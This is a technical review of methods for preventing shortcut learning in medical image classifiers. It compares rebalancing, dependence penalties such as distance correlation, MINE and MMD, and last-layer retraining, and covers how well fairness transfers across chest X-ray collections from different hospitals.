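Hospitals usually record a patient's sex and age, so in medicine the labels for a bias attribute often exist already. Anyone who has these labels can rebalance the training data. To test whether disentangling achieves more than rebalancing, Müller and Berens compared the two, alone and combined, on three sets of images. Their benchmark extends a pilot study by Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*.

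### Three datasets with a planted correlation

Each dataset has a target label and a bias attribute with two values each:

- **Digits:** the target label is whether a handwritten digit is 0–4 or 5–9, and the bias attribute is whether its strokes are thin or thick.
- **Chest X-rays:** the target label is pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the bias attribute is the patient's sex. The images come from CheXpert, a large public collection.
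- **Retinal scans:** the target label is the presence of drusen, small deposits under the retina. The bias attribute is a synthetic filter that suppresses a narrow band of spatial frequencies, to imitate noise from the scanner.

Müller and Berens subsampled the training images so that 95% were bias-aligned, while keeping the two values of each label about equally common. The pilot's X-ray set, built the same way, had 10,400 women without an effusion and 10,400 men with one, but only 546 women with an effusion and 546 men without one.

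The tests used each collection's original test set, a balanced selection from it, and an inverted selection in which 95% of the images were bias-conflicting. No retinal scan in the original test set had the filter.

The encoder turned each image into four numbers, two for the target label (the *task subspace*) and two for the bias attribute. One linear classifier predicted the label from the first pair, and another predicted the attribute from the second. Standard training, the baseline, used only these two classifiers' losses. Rebalancing used the same losses but sampled rare combinations of label and attribute more often, so in the pilot's X-ray set each of the 546 women with an effusion would appear about 19 times. The adversarial method applied gradient reversal to all four numbers. The other three methods added a penalty, with weight λ, for dependence between the two subspaces.

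### Three penalties for dependence

*Distance correlation* compares how far apart images lie in the two subspaces. For a batch of N images, one calculates the distance between every pair in the task subspace, and then shifts the resulting table so that each row and column averages zero. This gives a matrix A, and the bias subspace gives a matrix B in the same way. Then

dCov(z₁, z₂) = √(Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / N²),

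dCor(z₁, z₂) = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √(dCov(z₁, z₁) × dCov(z₂, z₂)).

The result is high when images that are far apart in one subspace tend to be far apart in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1 and, given unlimited data, equals 0 only if the subspaces are independent. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also detects nonlinear dependence.

*MINE* (mutual information neural estimation) trains a second network T to estimate mutual information. T receives a pair of subspace vectors and outputs a number. Some pairs come from the same image, and others combine the vectors of different images. For any T,

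I(z₁; z₂) ≥ (average of T over true pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

Training T to maximise the right-hand side brings it closer to the true value, and the encoder learns to make that value small.

Suppose each subspace contains exactly its own label. With a bias ratio of 95%, the two labels agree in 95% of true pairs and 50% of shuffled ones, so agreement is 1.9 times as common among true pairs and disagreement 0.1 times as common. The best T outputs the natural logarithms of these ratios, 0.64 and −2.30. The average of T over true pairs is 0.95 × 0.64 − 0.05 × 2.30 ≈ 0.49, and the second term is ln(0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = ln 1 = 0. The result is 0.49 nats, or 0.71 bits, which is the mutual information between two attributes with this correlation.

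If T has not trained enough, the estimate is too low and dependence can remain undetected in the encoder's output. Müller and Berens therefore updated T on several batches for each encoder update, which made MINE slow.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how different two distributions are. With a function k that is high for vectors close together, it is

(average k within z₁) + (average k within z₂) − 2 × (average k between z₁ and z₂).

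Müller and Berens apply this formula to the distributions of the two subspaces, which does not measure their dependence. If both subspaces contained identical copies of the patient's sex, they would depend on each other completely, yet the penalty would be about zero. Measuring dependence requires comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs, as MINE does.

Distance correlation and MINE both penalise any dependence, which conflicts with accurate prediction when the labels are correlated. Even a perfect split has a distance correlation of 0.9 and a mutual information of 0.71 bits in these training sets. After rebalancing, both values would be 0, so a perfect split would incur no penalty.

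### When the correlation reverses

The table shows the AUROC for the target label on the inverted test sets, multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance. Each entry gives the average and standard deviation over five training runs on different parts of the data.

| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88 ± 3 | 46 ± 4 | 74 ± 15 |
| Rebalancing | 97 ± 0 | 84 ± 5 | 90 ± 9 |
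| Adversary | 96 ± 1 | 64 ± 4 | 93 ± 5 |
| Adversary and rebalancing | 96 ± 1 | 72 ± 9 | 92 ± 4 |
| Distance correlation | 92 ± 1 | 49 ± 9 | 88 ± 5 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 ± 0 | 85 ± 4 | 98 ± 0 |
| MINE | 98 ± 1 | 85 ± 3 | 97 ± 1 |
| MINE and rebalancing | 97 ± 1 | 84 ± 3 | 97 ± 2 |
| MMD | 91 ± 1 | 49 ± 4 | 82 ± 3 |
| MMD and rebalancing | 97 ± 1 | 77 ± 3 | 93 ± 4 |

Standard training did worst everywhere. It scored 46 on X-rays, slightly below chance. A classifier that used only the patient's sex would score 5 on this test set, so the network had also learned some signs of disease.

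Müller and Berens conclude that rebalancing combined with distance correlation was the most consistent method. On X-rays and digits, the combination beat rebalancing alone by only one point, and on X-rays that difference is within the variation between runs. The clear gain was on retinal scans, where the score rose from 90 to 98, but the bias attribute there was synthetic and the scores for rebalancing alone varied a lot between runs. Adding the adversary to rebalancing lowered the score on X-rays from 84 to 72.

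Combining distance correlation with rebalancing improved far more on distance correlation alone than on rebalancing alone. Distance correlation alone scored 49 on X-rays, hardly better than standard training. This fits the calculation above, since without rebalancing the penalty applies even to a perfect split.

MINE has the same problem in theory, yet it scored 85 on X-rays without rebalancing, so it must have reached a compromise that left some dependence between the subspaces. Distance correlation may have failed to do so because it gives a weaker incentive to separate them. If the task subspace contains only the patient's sex, replacing it with a perfect split lowers mutual information from 1 bit to 0.71, but distance correlation only from 1 to 0.9. Müller and Berens did not test this explanation.

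In the pilot, MINE had an AUROC of 93.8 on held-out X-rays with the same correlation as the training data, compared with 98.5 for the baseline. On inverted X-rays, MINE scored 87.7 and rebalancing 79.8. The two were practically equal in the later benchmark, which used a smaller network.

On the original X-ray test set, rebalancing and MINE both scored 88 and standard training scored 79. All three scores were the same on the balanced set, as expected if sex and effusion are nearly uncorrelated in the full collection. The nine-point gain therefore measures recovery from a bias the researchers introduced. It does not show that either method would improve a classifier trained on the whole collection.

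### Sex in the task subspace

Müller and Berens measured leakage by predicting the labels of balanced test images from the 30 nearest neighbours in the task subspace. For the adversary, which has no separate subspaces, they used the whole representation. The table gives the accuracy on X-rays (chance is 50%) and the minutes until training converged.

| Method | Effusion recovered | Sex recovered | Minutes, X-rays | Minutes, digits |
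|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68% | 85% | 6 | 1 |
| Rebalancing | 76% | 67% | 2 | 1 |
| Adversary | 74% | 69% | 19 | 10 |
| Adversary and rebalancing | 77% | 61% | 8 | 3 |
| Distance correlation | 71% | 76% | 14 | 6 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 80% | 54% | 3 | 3 |
| MINE | 80% | 52% | 52 | 501 |
| MINE and rebalancing | 80% | 50% | 23 | 103 |
| MMD | 71% | 82% | 5 | 11 |
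| MMD and rebalancing | 73% | 60% | 1 | 1 |

After standard training, the subspace meant for the disease contained more information about the patient's sex than about the disease. Rebalancing reduced this leakage to 67%. Adding distance correlation nearly eliminated it and took only a minute longer. MINE separated the two labels about as well but took 52 minutes on X-rays and more than eight hours on the digits.

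Here disentangling has a clear advantage over rebalancing, but leakage did not always harm the predictions. On the digits, rebalancing alone left stroke thickness recoverable with 84% accuracy, slightly more than after standard training, yet it scored 97 on the inverted test. Rebalancing with MMD left thickness recoverable with 98% accuracy and also scored 97. Reddy and colleagues saw the same pattern on their digits with red and blue backgrounds.

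Müller and Berens suggest that MMD separated the subspaces poorly because it is sensitive to how features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that the MMD formula favors subspaces with similar distributions, whether or not they contain the same information. On retinal scans, MMD with rebalancing even raised the recoverability of the filter from 84% to 96%.

### Weaker correlations and other limits

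Müller and Berens repeated the training at bias ratios from moderate to 98%, always testing on the inverted set. On the digits, no method improved much on standard training at ratios up to 85%. The gains were about 5 to 10 points at 95% and reached 25 to 30 points at 98% for the best methods. On retinal scans, improvements began at ratios of about 90% to 93% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. X-rays were the only images on which several methods helped at ratios between 70% and 85%. Above 90%, the adversary became worse on X-rays unless combined with rebalancing.

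A hospital with a moderate correlation in its data might therefore gain little from any of these methods. Müller and Berens defend the choice of 95% by citing the COVID-19 collection of DeGrave and colleagues, in which disease and source were almost perfectly correlated.

The benchmark covers one bias attribute, which is known and labelled for every image. Müller and Berens note that a network may switch to another shortcut when it loses the first, and a test set that varies only the patient's sex would not reveal this.

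The latent spaces were also tiny. Four numbers can hold little unwanted information, and in some networks the points in the task subspace lay almost on a line, so a single number would have been enough. Ordinary image classifiers use hundreds of features, so a dependence penalty would have much more to control. Müller and Berens list larger latent spaces and several simultaneous bias attributes as future work.

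All test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the results cover a known correlation shift but not a move to a new hospital. The five runs used the same test patients, 827 for X-rays and 225 for retinal scans, so the standard deviations measure variation between training runs and not how much the scores would change with other patients.

### Balancing the data on other benchmarks

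Rebalancing also does well outside medicine. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared it with more elaborate methods on two image and two text datasets. They tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Bias labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
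|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Reweighting by target label | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

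Subsampling reduces every group to the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet the method had the highest worst-group accuracy. The network was pretrained on a large photo collection, which is probably why so few images were enough. Averaged over the datasets, each pass through the data took 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 minutes with Group DRO.

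The exception is MultiNLI, where the bias attribute is the presence of negation words. Only about 7% of the training examples contain such words, so the shortcut helps with few of them. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic in such cases because it discards most of the data to remove a mild correlation. Group DRO instead adjusts each group's weight during training.

Reweighting and subsampling both remove the correlation, but they behave differently in long training runs. In the linear case, the largest-margin rule does not depend on the examples' weights, so reweighting has no effect on separable data without regularisation or early stopping. Subsampling can change the rule because it removes examples. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting and by 1.5 with subsampling.

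Bias labels mattered most for choosing among trained networks. For the results in the table, Idrissi and colleagues chose every network by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires bias labels even for methods that train without them. When they chose by average accuracy instead, results fell by 10.4 points for subsampling, 14.9 for Group DRO and 19.7 for JTT.

In the pilot, Müller and colleagues rebalanced the images before setting aside a validation set. They therefore selected the rebalanced networks using balanced data and all the others using biased data. This difference may explain part of the success of rebalancing. If so, the disentangling methods might also have done better with balanced validation data.

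### Selecting data without bias labels

Subsampling requires bias labels, and the usual ways of selecting informative examples without them work poorly on biased data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) explains that these methods score each example by how hard it is to learn. Networks learn the bias attribute first, so the score mostly reflects that attribute. For example, a common bird may count as hard only because of its background, and an unusual bird may count as easy.

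Their method calculates two scores for each image:

1. Train a biased network, and after each pass through the data give more weight to the images with the lowest loss. These are mostly bias-aligned.
2. Freeze this network and train a second one. The loss uses the sum of the second network's outputs and the logarithms of the biased network's probabilities.
3. Add up each image's losses during training, separately for the two networks. One total measures how hard the bias attribute is to learn, and the other how hard the target is.
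4. Use both scores to select informative images with and without the spurious correlation, and train an ordinary network on them.

The sum in the second step makes the second network learn what the biased network missed. For a waterbird on land, the biased network might give "waterbird" a probability of 0.02. The log probabilities of the two labels are then −3.9 and −0.02, so the second network has to score "waterbird" almost 4 higher than the other label just to make the two equally likely. For a waterbird on water, the biased network already gives the right answer, so the second network has little left to learn.

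Standard training on 10% of the Waterbirds training images, selected this way, had a worst-group accuracy 11.33 points higher than standard training on all of them. Fazla and Hashemi report that it also beat methods that use bias labels. The selection still depends on LfF's assumption that the bias is easier to learn than the target.

### Retraining only the last layer

Standard training may learn the right features but fail because of how the last layer uses them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

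| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bias ratio 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Bias ratio 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Bias ratio 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks trained on biased data could recognise the birds almost as well as the network trained on images without backgrounds, but on ordinary images the background influenced their predictions more than the birds did. These networks were pretrained, so they may have acquired the ability to recognise birds before training on the biased data.

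Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on joined pairs of images. One set paired digits with vehicles, and Shah and colleagues had found that networks trained on it ignore the vehicle. In this set, the vehicle always determined the label and the digit was the bias attribute. At bias ratios of 95% and 99%, a linear classifier trained on balanced data could identify the vehicle from the network's features almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone. At 100%, this worked for pairs in which the harder image was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a vehicle.

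*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) trains a network in the standard way, keeps its features, and fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Only this set needs bias labels. DFR matched or beat more complex methods on several benchmarks with a fraction of the computation.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. The target label is whether a lesion is malignant, and the bias attribute is a coloured patch stuck to the skin. In the training data, 46% of benign cases and no malignant cases had a patch, so the researchers pasted patches into malignant images for retraining and testing.

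| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on malignant cases without a patch rose by 21 points, but accuracy on benign cases without one fell by 17. The original classifier was about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch, so the patch can't have caused most of its errors on malignant lesions. It was trained on 14,445 benign images and only 1,914 malignant ones, and refitting it on equal numbers of each would make it predict "malignant" more often. This could explain much of both changes.

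After DFR, the classifier was most accurate on images with a patch, whether the lesion was benign or malignant. It may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would create a new shortcut. Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image activated individual features. Some of the features retained by DFR responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one.

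*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) retrains the last layer without bias labels by giving more weight to examples that the original network predicts poorly. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* examines the finding that retraining can help even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training set. Its experiments did not support one proposed explanation, that retraining counteracts neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point.

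*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) traces the mixed features to a standard step in image networks, which usually average each feature over all positions in the image before the last layer. Suppose a feature has the value 8 at the position of a digit, 4 at the position of a vehicle, and 0 at two other positions. The average is 3, and the last layer can only change the weight of this mixture.

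Their method, DAR, replaces the average with an attention module, which calculates a weight for each position from the image's features. DAR trains this module and the last layer on a small balanced set and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In the example, the module could give the digit's position a weight near 0 and retain the vehicle's 4.

To measure the effect, Chew and Wang replaced either the vehicle or the digit with one from another image and compared how much the output changed. The vehicle accounted for 69.9% of the total change after standard training, 81.6% after DFR and 95.2% after DAR. The next table gives accuracy on bias-conflicting images for networks that were not pretrained.

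| Dataset | Standard training | Subsampling | Group DRO | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and vehicles | 67.5% | 72.9% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 75.1% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 81.6% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

DAR beat DFR on all four datasets and two others, by 1 to 4 points. But on Waterbirds, both did worse than subsampling and Group DRO. DFR gained only 6 points there over standard training. With a pretrained network, by contrast, Le and colleagues found that DFR raised accuracy on waterbirds on land backgrounds from 72.9% to 92.6%. The measures differ slightly, but the contrast suggests that many of the good features in the earlier experiments came from pretraining.

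Chew and Wang also found that DAR had no advantage over DFR on coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels. They did not test X-rays, where signs of a patient's sex may overlap with signs of disease.

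## Performance in hospitals and image domains not seen in training

Almost every test described so far used images from the same collection as the training data. At a new hospital, the patients, the equipment, the share of patients who are ill, and the link between the bias attribute and the disease can all differ at once. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested debiasing methods under such conditions, using six collections of chest X-rays.

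### Six collections of chest X-rays

Yang and colleagues trained their main set of networks on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, and tested them on the other five collections. The table gives the share of images with each finding. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.

| Collection | Location | Images | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Cardiomegaly | No finding |
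|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 20.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% | 39.8% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 38.6% | 8.7% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 53.8% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | 28.4% | – | – |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 5.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 7.5% | 0.7% | 22.6% | 41.2% |

Each network predicted one of the four findings. The bias attribute was age, sex, race, or sex and race combined. For each of these 16 combinations, Yang and colleagues compared six training methods:

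- standard training;
- resampling, a form of rebalancing;
- Group DRO;
- DANN, the gradient reversal method of Ganin and Lempitsky, with an adversary that predicts the patient's demographic group;
- CDANN, a variant of DANN that conditions on the target label;
- averaging the network's weights over the course of training, a general technique that does not target any bias.

With 12 combinations of settings and three random starts for each, this came to 3,456 networks.

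The researchers measured bias by a *fairness gap*, the difference in error rate between two groups of patients. For the three diseases, the error rate is the share of patients with the disease whom the network misses. For "no finding", it is the share of ill patients whom the network classifies as healthy. A network that uses age as a shortcut will tend to miss disease in the age group where it is rarer, which widens the gap, but a gap can also have other causes.

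On held-out images from Boston, the share of cardiomegaly cases missed by models with standard training differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80 or over. The debiasing methods group DRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping AUROC about the same, but resampling reduced the gaps only in some cases.

Closing the gap worsened aspects of performance that AUROC does not measure. A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the patients it gives a 70% probability of having a condition do have it. For "no finding", networks with smaller fairness gaps between age groups had larger differences in calibration between those groups (a correlation of −0.85). They also had lower average precision and F1 scores, which measure how well a classifier finds positive cases without false alarms.

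### Fairness gaps at other hospitals

Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, for every combination of finding and attribute. Fairness elsewhere was much harder to predict from fairness in Boston. For effusion and age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax with sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive correlation below 0.5.

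Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so the external results for race come from Stanford alone. These results show that fairness can fail to transfer to another hospital, but a single hospital is not enough to estimate how often that would happen.

To find out why a gap changes, Yang and colleagues split it into parts. For women and men,

new gap = old gap + (change in women's error rate) − (change in men's error rate).

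The researchers applied this to a network trained in the standard way on CheXpert to predict "no finding". At Stanford, the share of ill patients whom the network declared healthy was 0.1 percentage points lower among women than among men. In Boston, this share rose by 3.9 points among women and by 0.8 among men. Adding the 3.1-point difference between these increases to the Stanford gap of −0.1 gives 3.0 points, which matches the measured 3.2 within rounding. A method that only equalised the error rates at Stanford could not have prevented this gap, because those rates were already almost equal.

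These results concern fairness more than accuracy. The better debiasing methods left AUROC about the same in Boston, and AUROC transferred well, so these methods probably did not make the networks much more accurate elsewhere either.

### The network with the least demographic information

Hospitals usually have to choose which classifier to buy before seeing how it performs on their own patients. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a network based on its results at the training site. They first discarded networks whose AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best standard network. For each rule, they took the chosen network's fairness gap at an outside site and subtracted the gap of the fairest network available there. They averaged this difference over 42 combinations of dataset, finding and attribute, 16 of them from CheXpert.

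The two best selection rules chose the network with the least leakage of the attribute. They worked better than choosing the network with the smallest fairness gap on data from the training source. A separate comparison of training methods used each method's fairest network on that data, and DANN had the smallest average excess on data from other sources. The p-values for these comparisons are all about 10⁻¹² or smaller, but the tests appear to treat 1,000 resamples of the results as separate observations, so the p-values exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

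One possible explanation is that a small gap between age groups at the training hospital can result from errors that cancel. Suppose a network's reliance on age makes it miss disease in young patients, while blurred images make it miss disease equally often in old patients. The gap is zero at that hospital, but appears at one with sharper images, where the network misses disease less often in old patients. A network whose representation contains little information about age cannot rely much on age at any hospital.

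Leakage was a poor indicator of biased predictions in the experiments of Reddy and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues found that, among networks with the same task and training data, those with more leakage also had larger fairness gaps in Boston, with correlations from 0.59 (pneumothorax and sex) to 0.82 ("no finding" and age). These correlations do not show that leakage caused the gaps.

### Varying how much age a network encodes

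Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, examined the causal question by changing the amount of leakage deliberately. Their method, *shortcut testing*, has four steps:

1. Add a second output to the disease classifier that predicts the patient's age from the same representation.
2. Train many copies, each with a different multiplier on the gradient from the age output. A positive multiplier makes the encoder store more information about age, and a negative one is gradient reversal.
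3. Freeze each encoder and train a fresh linear model to predict age. A larger error means that the encoder stores less information about age.
4. Calculate the correlation between this error and the unfairness of the disease predictions. If unfairness falls as the error rises, the network was using age as a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues measured unfairness by how strongly the network's error rates change with age. They trained 125 networks to detect effusion in the NIH collection. A network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone. The multipliers produced age errors across this whole range. The researchers then repeated the experiment on two subsamples, one with a stronger link between age and effusion and one with almost none.

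| Training data | Average age difference, with and without effusion | Correlation of age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased subsample | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced subsample | about 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The test detected a strong shortcut where the researchers had planted one. In the biased subsample, gradient reversal roughly halved the unfairness. Balancing the data made the predictions fairer without lowering overall performance (an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.882 on the original data).

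The amount of age information alone was a poor indicator of fairness when the training data differed. Among networks with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life after balanced training and by 47% after biased training. A rule that picks the network with the least leakage should therefore compare only networks trained on the same data, as Yang and colleagues did.

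For a classifier of skin conditions, the test suggested that unfairness came from something other than a shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the classifier missed acne much more often in older patients. Yet changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on this disparity (a correlation of −0.18). Brown and colleagues suggest that the condition may look different in some groups, or that the quality of labels and images may differ. But the acne result does not rule out a weak shortcut, because the correlation that counted as a shortcut for effusion was hardly stronger, at −0.22.

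All of these tests used held-out images from the same collections as the training data. They show whether a network relies on age in those collections, but not whether removing that reliance helps at another hospital.

### An adversary trained on healthy patients

Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, designed an adversary for brain scans, where age and disease can have similar effects. They wanted to detect HIV infection in scans of 122 patients (average age 51) and 223 healthy people (average age 45). HIV accelerates brain ageing, so removing every sign of age could also remove signs of the infection.

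Their network, CF-Net, therefore trains its adversary only on the healthy participants. Since they all have the same target label, the adversary cannot exploit the correlation between age and disease. The adversary learns to maximize the squared correlation between predicted and true age, while the encoder learns to minimize it. Unlike Funke and Vicol's shuffling method, the squared correlation also works for a continuous attribute such as age.

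The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on patients and the accuracy on healthy participants. In the age-matched group, patients and healthy participants had nearly the same age distribution.

| Participants | Standard training | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Age-matched | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Age-matched, younger half | 59.7% | 69.0% |
| Age-matched, older half | 75.3% | 82.4% |

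The improvements were statistically significant for the age-matched group and its younger half. CF-Net detected 63% of the younger patients with HIV, while the standard network detected only 36% because most young people in the training data were healthy. A newly trained adversary could predict the age of healthy participants almost perfectly from the standard network's representation (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all from CF-Net's (0.12).

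CF-Net's performance also depended on which participants its adversary trained on. In another experiment, the networks predicted the sex of adolescents from brain scans, and the bias attribute was the stage of puberty, which girls start earlier. On a group matched for puberty, standard training scored 87.3%. CF-Net scored 88.5% when its adversary trained on boys, 84.3% when it trained on girls and 83.3% when it trained on both. The researchers attribute the difference between boys and girls to the small number of girls in early puberty in the data. The low score for both groups together is consistent with the limits on full independence described earlier.

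In a third experiment, CF-Net reduced the average error in estimating children's age from X-rays of the hand from 13.8 to 11.2 months.

None of these tests used an independent site. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl divided the brain scans into five parts and tested on each in turn. For the hand X-rays, they set aside a random quarter for testing. The matched groups are reshuffled test sets, and the results show less reliance on one known attribute within one source.

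### Photographs, drawings and tissue images

Research on natural images offers more tests on new sources, under the name *domain generalisation*. A *domain* is a set of images with a common origin or style, such as photographs or cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets with several domains each. They trained models on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested them on the one left out. In this setting, DANN's adversary tries to predict which domain an image came from.

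They compared nine methods, drew 20 random settings for each, and repeated this three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings, based on accuracy on different images: held-out images from the training domains, images from a training domain left out for this purpose, or images from the test domain. The third requires labelled data from the new domain. The table gives average accuracy on the test domains. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains without using an adversary.

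| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on a left-out training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

Both adversarial methods did slightly worse than standard training, no matter how the researchers chose the settings. No method beat standard training by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that standard training did so well because they used strong data augmentation, careful tuning, and larger networks than those in earlier work.

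Most DomainBed datasets do not test whether a model relies on spurious correlations. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, the domain probably carries no information about the label in six of the seven datasets, so an adversary that removes domain information has no shortcut to remove. The exception is a version of coloured MNIST in which the relation between image and label changes between domains. DANN scored 51.5% on this dataset and standard training scored 52.0%, with settings chosen on the training domains.

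Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, tested spurious correlations and new sources separately. They trained more than 85,000 networks with 19 methods on six datasets, and created three kinds of shift. If the target label is the shape of an object and the bias attribute is its colour:

- under a *spurious correlation*, most hearts in the training data are red and most ellipses blue;
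- under *low-data drift*, the training data contain only a few red objects of any shape;
- under an *unseen data shift*, they contain no red objects at all.

The test data always contained every combination equally often. The best method depended on the shift. CycleGAN, an image generator that learns to change the bias attribute of a training image, much as AdvMix changes colours, performed best under spurious correlation. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, performed best under low-data drift. Pretraining and simple augmentation were the most consistent under unseen data shift. CycleGAN's gains were smaller under these last two shifts. The best method on a reshuffled test can therefore do worse than others when the attribute takes a new value.

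Wiles and colleagues conclude that disentangling and methods such as DANN bring limited improvements, if any. They tested disentangling with the β-VAE. DANN was generally the best of the more complex methods. It did well under unseen data shift and was among the best on Camelyon17, the tissue images with tumours, when the test images came from hospitals absent from the training data. Pretraining on photographs did not help on Camelyon17, and random colour changes lowered accuracy there, although they were essential on two other datasets.

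The ranking also depends on the target label. When Wiles and colleagues made colour the target label and tested on shapes missing from the training data, every method, including standard training, performed almost perfectly. Nam and colleagues had found the same with biases that are harder to learn than the target.

Both comparisons are now several years old, and pretrained models have become much larger. *Zero-shot* models can classify images without training on labelled examples of the task, and fine-tuning then adapts them to it. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) mixes the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning. A mix with 40% fine-tuned weights raised accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3% before fine-tuning to 80.5%, and average accuracy on five test sets with other kinds of image, such as sketches, from 58.1% to 63.5%. The procedure uses no adversary and no labels for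 a bias attribute, so it is a strong baseline for methods that need both.

Pretraining does not remove the problem. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) reports that earlier work could often recover sensitive attributes from medical image embeddings, and that bias may persist even after a projection meant to remove it.

### Why a reshuffled test can be too optimistic

A real dataset may contain several shortcuts at once. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) describes a hip fracture detector that benefited from both the scanner model and whether a scan was marked "urgent". Even if someone removed the scanner information and balanced the test set across scanner models, the detector could still score well by using the urgency marks. The same review mentions a pneumonia detector that associated the disease with portable X-ray machines. At a hospital that uses these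 machines for most patients, such a detector could raise many false alarms, even if an adversary had removed every sign of the patient's age and sex.

Even without a shortcut, predictions can also become less useful when a disease is more or less common. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of effusions and gives a false alarm for 20% of the other images at every hospital. In Boston, where 20% of the images show an effusion, 50% of its positive predictions would be correct, compared with 72% at Stanford and 20% in Alicante. AUROC would not show this difference because it does not depend on how common the disease is. Balanced test sets also hide the problem because their proportions are fixed in advance. When Yang and colleagues balanced a test set for disease, age and race, some fairness gaps shrank but significant ones remained, so differences in prevalence cannot fully explain the gaps.

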